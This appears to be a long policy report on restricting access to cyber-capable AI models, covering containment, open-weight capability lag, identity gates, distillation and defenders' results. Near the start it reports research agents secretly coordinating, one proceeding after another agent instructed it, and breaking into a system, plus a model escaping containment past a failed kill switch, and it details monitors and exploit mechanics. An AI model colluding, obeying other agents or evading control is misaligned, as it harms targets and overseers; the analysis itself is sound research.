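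METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read some of the agents' reasoning. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they warned were often unreliable, to go through more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report, but METR wrote that the company removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. The main facts are better supported than the motives, since OpenAI and METR both describe the secret communication and the break-in.

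No rule about customers would have stopped the attack, because no customer took part. The research model had never left the company, and the staff who ran the test were authorised to do so. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still limited to government-approved customers on 8 July, when the agents set up the message board they used to plan the attack. That limit did not apply to OpenAI's own use of the model.

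In a similar case, Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up a test incorrectly, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on the congressman's website. Vetted access is designed to admit trusted partners like this testing company.

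Stopping all use of a model, including by staff, does prevent it from acting. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to a model for long-running tasks after the model took unwanted actions during limited internal use, then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. Such a pause gives a developer time to make repairs, but choosing who may use the model afterwards does not fix its behaviour.

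OpenAI's later tests give some support to its belief that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. During ExploitGym, a model's rate of attempts to compromise computer systems could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness. OpenAI also found that its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if they had been turned on for this test. The company made both estimates knowing what to look for, so they may be too optimistic about the next incident.

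Some of the agents refused to join the attack. Another recognised that the attack might be unauthorised and paused, but went ahead after a different agent posted a message telling it to. This weakness matters for prompt injection because the agent, like the bank's assistant, acted on an instruction from a source with no authority to give it. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such instructions.

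### Limiting what the model can reach

OpenAI's main response was to restrict its models instead of its customers. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes security measures that "limit what AI systems can access or affect". The company now more strongly isolates programs that run model-written code. It has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced the number of permissions that are always on. It designed its networks so that breaking through one barrier should not be enough to reach the internet.

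These measures take time and computing power. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its systems, and estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The measures also failed at least once. On 20 September, an internal research model gained limited internet access that OpenAI had meant to block, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that a kill switch had also failed.

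OpenAI then said it would no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and they found some ways through, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By November the company had a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But OpenAI acknowledged that it could not guarantee its barriers would hold against more capable models, 凤凰网 reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore treats isolation as one layer of protection, alongside training models to behave as intended, blocking dangerous output and monitoring.

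A developer can keep a model offline during training, but a bank's email assistant has to read email. The bank therefore has to choose permissions narrow enough to contain a mistake and broad enough for the assistant to be useful, which it can do because it controls the harness. A criminal who buys access to the same model will build a different harness and connect any tools they like, so permissions like the bank's won't restrain them. The provider has to rely instead on its safeguards, its monitoring and its decision about whom to serve.

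OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting companies, businesses that deploy AI and users to secure the systems they each control. This would suit OpenAI because it would make customers responsible for part of the problem, though it also matches how the bank's risk arises. The provider can train its model to ignore instructions in a stranger's email, but only the bank can decide whether the assistant that reads the email may also open its customer files.

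## Whether attackers can get the same capability elsewhere

Refusing to serve an attacker prevents harm only if the attacker cannot get equivalent help elsewhere. Researchers have compared restricted models with available ones on several kinds of hacking work, and how they compare depends heavily on the task. Most recent models can recognise a simple flaw in a short piece of code selected for them. Finding a flaw in a large program with no hint of where to look is much harder. Carrying out a whole attack on a network requires different skills, because the model has to plan and recover from mistakes for hours.

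Testers often switch off a hosted model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so its score may overstate what someone with an ordinary account would get from it. By contrast, people who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

### Recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code

In Anthropic's retest of the tasks in Amazon's report, weaker and rival models found the same flaws as Fable 5 and wrote the same exploit. Losing access to Fable 5 in June would therefore have done little to stop an attacker from carrying out these tasks. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and its post does not give the prompts, the number of attempts or how often the models reported flaws that did not exist. The flaws were also already known, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

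The security company AISLE tested small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had just publicised. Within two days of the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that these models could recover much of the same analysis. His main example was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, which lets a stranger take full control of machines that share files over a network in a certain way. One function copies a login credential from an incoming message into a block of memory with about 90 bytes free. The function accepts credentials of up to 400 bytes, so an attacker can overwrite more than 300 bytes of memory next to the block.

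Fort asked eight models, most of them open-weight, to assess the security of this function. All eight found the overflow. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

The models did much worse on the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which depends on a subtle error in how the code compares very large numbers. Only one of the eight worked out the whole flaw. Another, which had assessed the FreeBSD function well, described the OpenBSD code as "robust to such scenarios".

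Fort's design made the task much easier than the one Mythos Preview had faced. He gave the models the faulty function, explained where its input came from, and sometimes hinted at the kind of error to look for. He acknowledges this and treats the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully automatic search, but argues that a good harness narrows the search in much the same way. That argument may be right, but AISLE has a commercial interest in it because it operates such a harness.

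False alarms are a bigger problem for his result. After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, Fort gave both versions to six models, three times each. All six found the flaw in the faulty version every time. Only one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, called the repaired version safe every time, and three called it vulnerable every time. Those three gave the same verdict with or without the flaw, so their verdict alone would not help anyone searching an unfamiliar program.

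### Finding new flaws and writing exploits

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, gave models a task closer to the original. It tested three leading American models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two Chinese ones on the same two flaws. Each model got eight attempts at each flaw with the whole file and eight with only the faulty function.

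The American models named the right flaw as their main finding, at least in part, in 2 of 48 attempts when given the whole file and in 40 of 48 when given only the function. Most of the difficulty was therefore in knowing where to look, which Fort's test had left out. Some of the failures were close, however. In seven of its eight whole-file attempts on FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 first reported a different flaw, then corrected itself and named the right function, so a user who checked both would have found the flaw.

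Semgrep used one simple prompt. Anthropic's set-up, as Fort describes it, ranks a program's files by how exposed they are to attack, lets the model run code to test hypotheses, and confirms flaws with a tool that detects certain memory errors. Neither Fort nor Semgrep tested Mythos Preview, so their results cannot show how much of Anthropic's success came from the model and how much from the set-up. Both tests are from April, and much stronger models have come out since.

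An attacker who has found a flaw still has to write a working exploit, and the restricted models had a clearer lead at that step. The FreeBSD overflow left room for about 300 bytes, but Mythos Preview's attack needed more than 1,000, so the model split it across 15 requests that each wrote 32 bytes. When Fort described the same constraint to the cheaper models, none of their answers included this method. Several included shorter attacks that might also work, but Fort did not run them.

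A larger test in July found a similar gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot was about to release with open weights. The testers asked it to write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most serious kind of exploit lets the attacker run any code they like. Kimi K3 never produced one, while the leading American models, with their safeguards off, did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

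### What the harness contributes

Attackers can partly make up for a weaker model by building better software around it, but the evidence on how much this helps is uneven. The harness that Riegler and colleagues built around a tiny model, described earlier, found all nine flaws planted in a test program of only about 550 lines. The search took about four minutes on a laptop.

Without the hand-made parts, the model pointed to the right line for two flaws but confirmed none. Even in the full harness, the model contributed very little. Hand-written search patterns and test inputs accounted for seven flaws, and another component also found the one flaw credited to the model. The result shows why a model shouldn't be credited with its harness's work, but it is weak evidence that a harness can make a poor model dangerous, because ordinary testing tools found nearly all the flaws.

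A test on one program with planted flaws also cannot show how well the harness would work on real software. Riegler and colleagues improved the harness over five versions against the same nine flaws, so its perfect score partly reflects their knowledge of the answers. One early version scored 100% only because it read labels the researchers had left in the program's comments. Real programs can be thousands of times longer, and nobody has a complete list of their flaws to check the results against.

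AgentFlow is stronger evidence that the harness matters. This automated search for better harnesses found ten new browser flaws. Two were critical and let an attacker break out of the sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. Riegler and colleagues report that AgentFlow used an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters active at a time.

The search ran on 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each, that would cost about $65,000. Few amateurs would spend this much, but a government or a large criminal group could. Anyone who got a copy of the finished harness would avoid much of the cost.

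So a well-funded attacker can already find new flaws without a restricted model. Riegler and colleagues cite no test of AgentFlow and Mythos Preview on the same browser, so AgentFlow does not show that such an attacker would find as many flaws as Mythos Preview would. A better harness would probably help a stronger model too, so the gap between the models could remain even as both improved.

### Carrying out a whole attack

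AISI tests whole attacks on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. Mythos Preview was the first to complete the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a range with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview within weeks, both on this attack and on AISI's expert-level tasks. The two models scored about 70% on those tasks, while the next best, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 52.4% and 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's lead over its closest American rival was therefore very short, though GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are both hosted.

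Open-weight models took longer than hosted models to complete The Last Ones. In the July test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. By then, four publicly released hosted models had completed it, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports results from three new ranges with stronger defences. One of them has real-time antivirus software and fully patched machines. On that range, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A successful run cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro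 Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for this comparison. It used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it, and the model refused none of the tasks. On these ranges at least, anyone can now download roughly the ability that the US government tried to keep from foreigners in June.

The best hosted models have since moved further ahead. Both of OpenAI's Astra models had completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, but neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 did. AISI had spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

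Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A real company might well do better against the Astra models. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was new in June, never completed the same range.

The security company Irregular saw the same pattern on its test of long attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero. Hosted models completed some of the attacks in early 2026, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 had done so by the time Irregular published *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular later found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on this test, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers who rely on open-weight models keep gaining abilities that only hosted models used to have, but open-weight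 models have not yet caught up with the newest hosted ones.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, estimated that open-weight models lag hosted models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI measures the lag by finding the older hosted model whose results an open-weight model matches, then counting the months between their releases.

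| Open-weight model | Test | Hosted model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months, to the release of the weights |

AISI trusts its short tasks more than its ranges for this purpose, because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. In another study that month, AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so small differences in score are weak evidence. In December it concluded that the lag had "broadly held".

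A model that lags by a few months can be much less capable. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model five months behind can handle tasks only about half as long. This helps explain why Kimi K3 failed on all 41 of the browser flaws in July even though it was only months behind.

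In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. An open-weight model matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks in about five months, so the forecast now looks a little slow, although only one company has been shown to catch up. AISI's ranges also do not test how well models find unknown flaws in large programs, the ability that was Anthropic's main reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April.

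Open-weight developers can hold back some ability before release. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). But Kimi K3 had scored only 33%. The new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The later training therefore added far more hacking skill than Moonshot removed.

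A likely reason is that hacking draws on general skills that developers want to improve. Riegler and colleagues cite AISI's suggestion that offensive ability may be a by-product of progress in coding, reasoning and working independently. A developer cannot remove those skills without ruining the product. People who download the weights can also train the model on material the developer left out. AISI found that similar filtering worked in open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo its effect.

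### How much of a head start a restriction gives

The lag limits what a restriction can achieve. Suppose defenders get a restricted model on the first day and attackers get nothing comparable until an open-weight model catches up or the restriction fails. Defenders still need time to check a flaw, write a patch and get users to install it, so their useful head start is the time until attackers catch up minus the time those steps take.

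If attackers get the same capability elsewhere five months after defenders do, access restrictions hold until then, and patches take three months, defenders have a useful head start of two months. A flaw they find at the end of the first month is fixed by the end of the fourth, before attackers have the capability. A flaw they find at the end of the third month stays open until the end of the sixth, which gives attackers a month to find and use it.

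| Lag | Gate holds for | Patches take | Useful head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | The whole lag | 1 month | 4 months |
| 5 months | The whole lag | 3 months | 2 months |
| 7 months | The whole lag | 3 months | 4 months |
| 5 months | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| 5 months | 2 months | 3 months | None |

In these illustrative figures, cutting a month from patching time adds as much to the useful head start as an extra month of lag. In the second row, cutting patching time from three months to one would double the head start, and so would two more months of lag. A company or government that restricts a model has little control over how quickly foreign developers catch up, but it can do more to speed up patching, for example by paying people to check and repair flaws.

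Organisations admitted late also have less time to find and patch flaws before attackers can get a similar model. The first partners in Project Glasswing got Mythos Preview about seven months before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June had about five. If patches took three months, the first group had four months to find flaws and the second had two. This assumes that K3.1 Pro is as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws, which AISI did not test. If it is worse, both groups had longer.

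The calculation leaves out other factors. Attackers need time to learn to use a new model, which helps defenders, but some users never install patches. Access restrictions can also fail for one customer without failing for everyone, and a single stolen account does less damage than published weights.

The head start also differs from one flaw to another. If a weak public model can already recognise and exploit a flaw, as with those in Amazon's report, restricting a stronger model gives defenders no extra time. The head start is longest for work that only the newest models can do, such as breaking into a network like Zero Energy. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one will match it between March and June 2027. To patch a flaw before then, defenders who need three months would have to find it by some point between mid-December and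 mid-March.

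## Whether the gates keep out the people they are meant to

A head start also ends early if the wrong people get access. Every access restriction relies on a gate, the check that decides who gets in, and that check can wrongly admit or wrongly refuse someone.

### The two errors

Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a restricted model, and 50 of them want it for attacks. If the checks stop 90% of the attackers and wrongly refuse 5% of everyone else, they let in five attackers and turn away about 500 honest applicants. More than 90% of those refused are honest, because honest applicants far outnumber attackers.

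The company can loosen or tighten its checks, which trades one error for the other.

| Checks | Share of attackers stopped | Share of honest applicants refused | Attackers admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 1% | 20 | About 100 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 5 | About 500 |
| Strict | 98% | 20% | 1 | About 2,000 |

In these invented figures, moving from light to medium checks turns away about 27 more honest people for each extra attacker stopped, and moving from medium to strict turns away about 370 more. Strict checks may still be right for a model that could help one person black out a city, but they would make little sense for a model that only helps with petty fraud. Companies also have to choose how strict to be without knowing their error rates, since they cannot count the attackers they failed to notice.

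Unlike the 50 attackers in the example, real attackers differ in how hard they try. A curious user may give up when a website asks for a passport, but a determined one will try again under another name. If each new application had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who applied seven times would have a better than even chance of getting in. The few attackers who pass are therefore likely to be the most persistent and best equipped, so stopping 90% of attackers may prevent much less than 90% of the harm.

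OpenAI lets each identity document verify only one organisation every 90 days for access to its advanced models, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese news report. This limit slows down a person with one passport, but not a group that can recruit many passport holders.

### Identity and nationality checks

When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. This kept out all the foreign nationals the order covered, but it also shut out every American customer, whom the order did not bar.

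Anthropic was already introducing identity checks, though for other reasons. Wallstreetcn reported that the company emailed users about them on 10 June, two days before the order. Its new privacy policy took effect on 8 July. By mid-June, an ordinary ChatGPT user had posted a screenshot of a request for an identity document and a live video of their face.

Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The company does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. It says it is introducing the checks for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities. A spokesperson said the policy covers a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require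 government ID for some users* (2026).

An appeal can correct many wrongful refusals, but it also gives attackers a second chance. In the medium row of the table, the checks refused about 500 honest applicants and 45 attackers. Suppose all of them appeal, and the identity check clears 90% of the honest people and 20% of the attackers. About 50 honest people would still be shut out, and nine more attackers would get in, bringing the total to 14. Whether that is worthwhile again depends on how much harm each attacker can do.

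Gizmodo reported speculation that Anthropic could use its new checks to satisfy the June order by admitting only proven US citizens. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. But Anthropic's checks do not establish nationality reliably, because they accept driving licences, which many foreigners in the United States hold. A passport is better evidence, but a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States would show a French passport despite not counting as foreign under the export rules.

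Even a perfect nationality check would be a poor test of intent, because it would admit an American criminal and reject a Canadian hospital's security engineer. The check makes more sense if the government mainly fears foreign intelligence services, but these services are also the applicants best able to obtain an American identity or recruit an American to apply for them.

Identity checks may already be excluding some people because of their nationality. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported in October that several Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, had lost their Claude accounts after verifying their identity. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and the only evidence is what the users have said. If they are right, the subscriber in New Zealand was excluded for holding a Russian passport,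 rather than for living in a particular place or for anything they had asked Claude to do.

People who are wrongly excluded need to know the rule and how to challenge a decision. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, asks who sets the tiers of access, what published criteria they use, and what recourse those people have. Published criteria would help honest applicants, but attackers would also learn from them what to fake.

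### The group that reached Mythos Preview

Vetting applicants does not stop people who get access without applying. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, a small group in a private online forum gained access to the model. The group kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the forum was a Discord chat and that the group got in partly through a member who worked for an outside contractor.

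The users supported their story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the activity had reached its own systems.

Anthropic may have chosen its partners well and still had this problem, because giving an organisation access also means giving access to the people who work there. If 50 approved organisations each let 20 employees and contractors use a model, 1,000 people have access, but the developer has probably vetted only the 50 organisations closely. The developer's own suppliers add more people. Any of these people can share a login or misuse one.

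The group reportedly did no harm with Mythos Preview, but it could have. It had access to the model for two weeks before Bloomberg's report on 21 April. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that its own monitoring had not caught the group first, although the company did not say so. Supervision of hosted models is supposed to make up for mistakes in controlling access, but it apparently failed here, even though Anthropic was restricting this model more tightly than any other.

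The same launch may also have shown the opposite error, which is keeping out people who should have access. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the Discord group had Mythos before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US government body that helps protect civilian networks. Anthropic's programme was small enough to leave out defenders with a very strong claim to access, even though the company had not mistaken the agency for an attacker.

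### False accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers got round this rule with about 24,000 fake accounts and used them to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

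The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, no more than a busy customer might make. The developers went through companies that resell access to AI models, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Even a very accurate gate fails against an opponent like this. If someone tries to open 20,000 accounts and the checks stop 99% of them, 200 still get through.

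Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the routes people most often exploited to set up false accounts. Developers create such programmes to make access easier for people they want to help, but the easier access also attracts impostors.

The figures come only from Anthropic, which has an interest in them. It competes with all three developers, and it argues in its post that the findings justify US export controls on advanced chips, which it supports. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. But according to Just Security, OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, made a similar complaint about one of them, telling a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round OpenAI's access restrictions.

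Anthropic did not measure how much the answers improved the other companies' models. Moonshot later released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. The published evidence does not show whether Claude's answers contributed much to that result. If they did, leaks through Anthropic's access restrictions helped shorten its head start.

### What monitoring caught

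The distillation campaigns got past the gate, but Anthropic could observe them because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

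A single request to analyse some data carefully looks harmless, and usually is. Anthropic became suspicious only when hundreds of accounts, acting together, sent tens of thousands of variations on one request. It then shared the technical signs of the campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, which could make the next campaign harder to run elsewhere.

Hosting also allowed Anthropic to describe an attack from late 2025. According to Anthropic's account, which RUSI summarises, a group sponsored by the Chinese state used a commercially available model and a custom harness to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. The group did not need a restricted model or a place in a vetted programme.

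A stricter identity check might not stop hackers who work for a government. They have less to fear from foreign investigators than ordinary criminals do, and their employer can supply them with convincing documents. A provider has a better chance of noticing what they do with an account than of discovering who they are.

These cases are evidence for hosted access, but we can infer little from them about how often monitoring works, because companies can report only the abuse they detect. Anthropic does not say when the three distillation campaigns began, so we can't tell how long they ran before anyone noticed, and the 16 million exchanges had already taken place.

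Distillation is also unusually easy to detect, because it requires an enormous number of questions. An attack on 30 organisations leaves fewer traces than distillation does, and a person who wants one exploit may need only a single account for an afternoon.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Governments and employers that ban a chatbot usually want to protect its users or the data they enter. Such bans test how well access restrictions work when the people they block are mostly ordinary users with little reason to hide.

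Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The authority lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, economists could measure its effects by comparing Italians with their neighbours.

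*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers in Italy with others in Austria, France and Spain. It followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and four after it. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of the Italians' code, although they resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. Less experienced Italian programmers produced slightly more for a few days.

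Many Italians appear to have looked for a way round the block. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 percentage points higher than the researchers would have expected without it. The increase averaged about 21 points over the week. These points are on a scale that Google standardises for each country and period, and are not shares of all Italian searches. Use of one part of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by roughly 9%.

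Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use, and people who searched for a VPN did not necessarily use one. Their finding on output does not show whether programmers got round the ban either. Programmers may have kept working normally because they got round it, because they switched to another AI tool that was still available, or because ChatGPT did not yet matter much to their work.

People who cite the Italian ban as a damaging failure may be relying on an early draft that the 2024 paper replaced. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimated that Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. That estimate covered only new software releases by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and the draft's broader measures of activity showed no significant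 fall.

A longer study suggests that the ban did stop many people. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced the Italians' code output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more.

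That fall in output is an average over all the Italian developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. A fall like this would be hard to explain if nearly every user had quickly got around the block. Bonabi and colleagues also tested whether VPNs or other AI models could have distorted their results, and concluded that any effect was probably small. Another change in Italy that month could still account for part of the difference.

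The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Four days is a short time to detect a 6% change in work that often takes weeks. Most likely, some Italians evaded the ban almost at once while many others went without. Employers probably made the ban more effective, because many do not allow VPNs on their computers. This evidence does not show how the ban would have affected attackers, who would have had a stronger reason to get around it than a programmer with a deadline.

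Evasion also mattered less in Italy than it would for a ban on a dangerous model. The authority wanted OpenAI to change how it handled personal data, and the company had to respond even if thousands of Italians still used ChatGPT through a VPN.

### Bans on DeepSeek and in the workplace

Starting in early 2025, several governments barred their staff from using DeepSeek. That February, Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove the company's products from government devices, and Taiwan and several US states made similar rules. A central worry was that officials would send confidential information to a company in China, where the government could demand it.

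Bans on DeepSeek's app on government devices protect data but leave the model as available as before. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them on their own computer without sending the company anything. The bans are easier to enforce than Italy's national block on ChatGPT, because a government can prevent an app from running on the devices it issues. It has much less control over an official who copies a document to a personal phone.

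Companies face the same difficulty. Samsung's 2023 ban came after staff shared source code and meeting notes with ChatGPT, according to the Infosecurity Magazine article *Gartner*. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. Leaders at 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools the organisation had prohibited. The respondents came from North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, according to a separate Gartner release (2025).

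The survey shows that breaches of workplace bans are common, but not that the bans fail. Its 69% figure counts organisations, not employees, and includes those that only suspect a breach. Suppose 300 people at a firm would paste company documents into a public chatbot if it were allowed, and a ban stops 270 of them. The firm would still be part of the 69% if it suspected any of the other 30.

The remaining 30 may pose a disproportionate risk. If they move to personal accounts and devices, the firm can no longer see what they share, and they have a reason to hide any mistake. Gartner predicts that more than 40% of enterprises will have a security or compliance incident linked to unauthorised AI by 2030. Gartner sells advice on such problems, but the mechanism is plausible. It recommends that companies set clear rules on which tools staff may use, conduct regular audits, and assess AI risks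 when buying software.

An approved alternative should reduce evasion further, because most employees who break the rule want help with their work and don't want to harm the firm. People who want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere, as Gomes acknowledges. A ban with an approved chatbot is therefore a reasonable response to carelessness, which was Samsung's problem. It offers little protection against an employee who intends to steal source code, because that person can copy the files without a chatbot.

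## What defenders lose when access is restricted

Access restrictions that keep out attackers also keep out some people who would have used the model to protect computer systems. The amount of security lost depends on what those people would have achieved. The results of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has given selected organisations access to its Mythos models since April 2026, are a rough guide to what that might be.

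### What the chosen defenders found

Anthropic reported in May that most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within a month. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Mozilla's results come closest to showing what a defender without Mythos would miss. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model. But Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the change of model might not explain the whole difference.

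By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that partners found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

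Outsiders cannot check most of these figures because the partners were searching their own private code. However, there was a jump in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations added about 1,300 serious flaws to the list in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. Other AI models were also getting better at finding flaws in the spring, so Glasswing may account for only part of the rise.

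### Flaws found and flaws patched

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, so the number of patches is a better measure of security than the number of discoveries. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, a German analysis, that outsiders can follow repairs only in the open-source part of the programme. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without announcing it.

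*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave the figures for open-source vulnerability reports and patches on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
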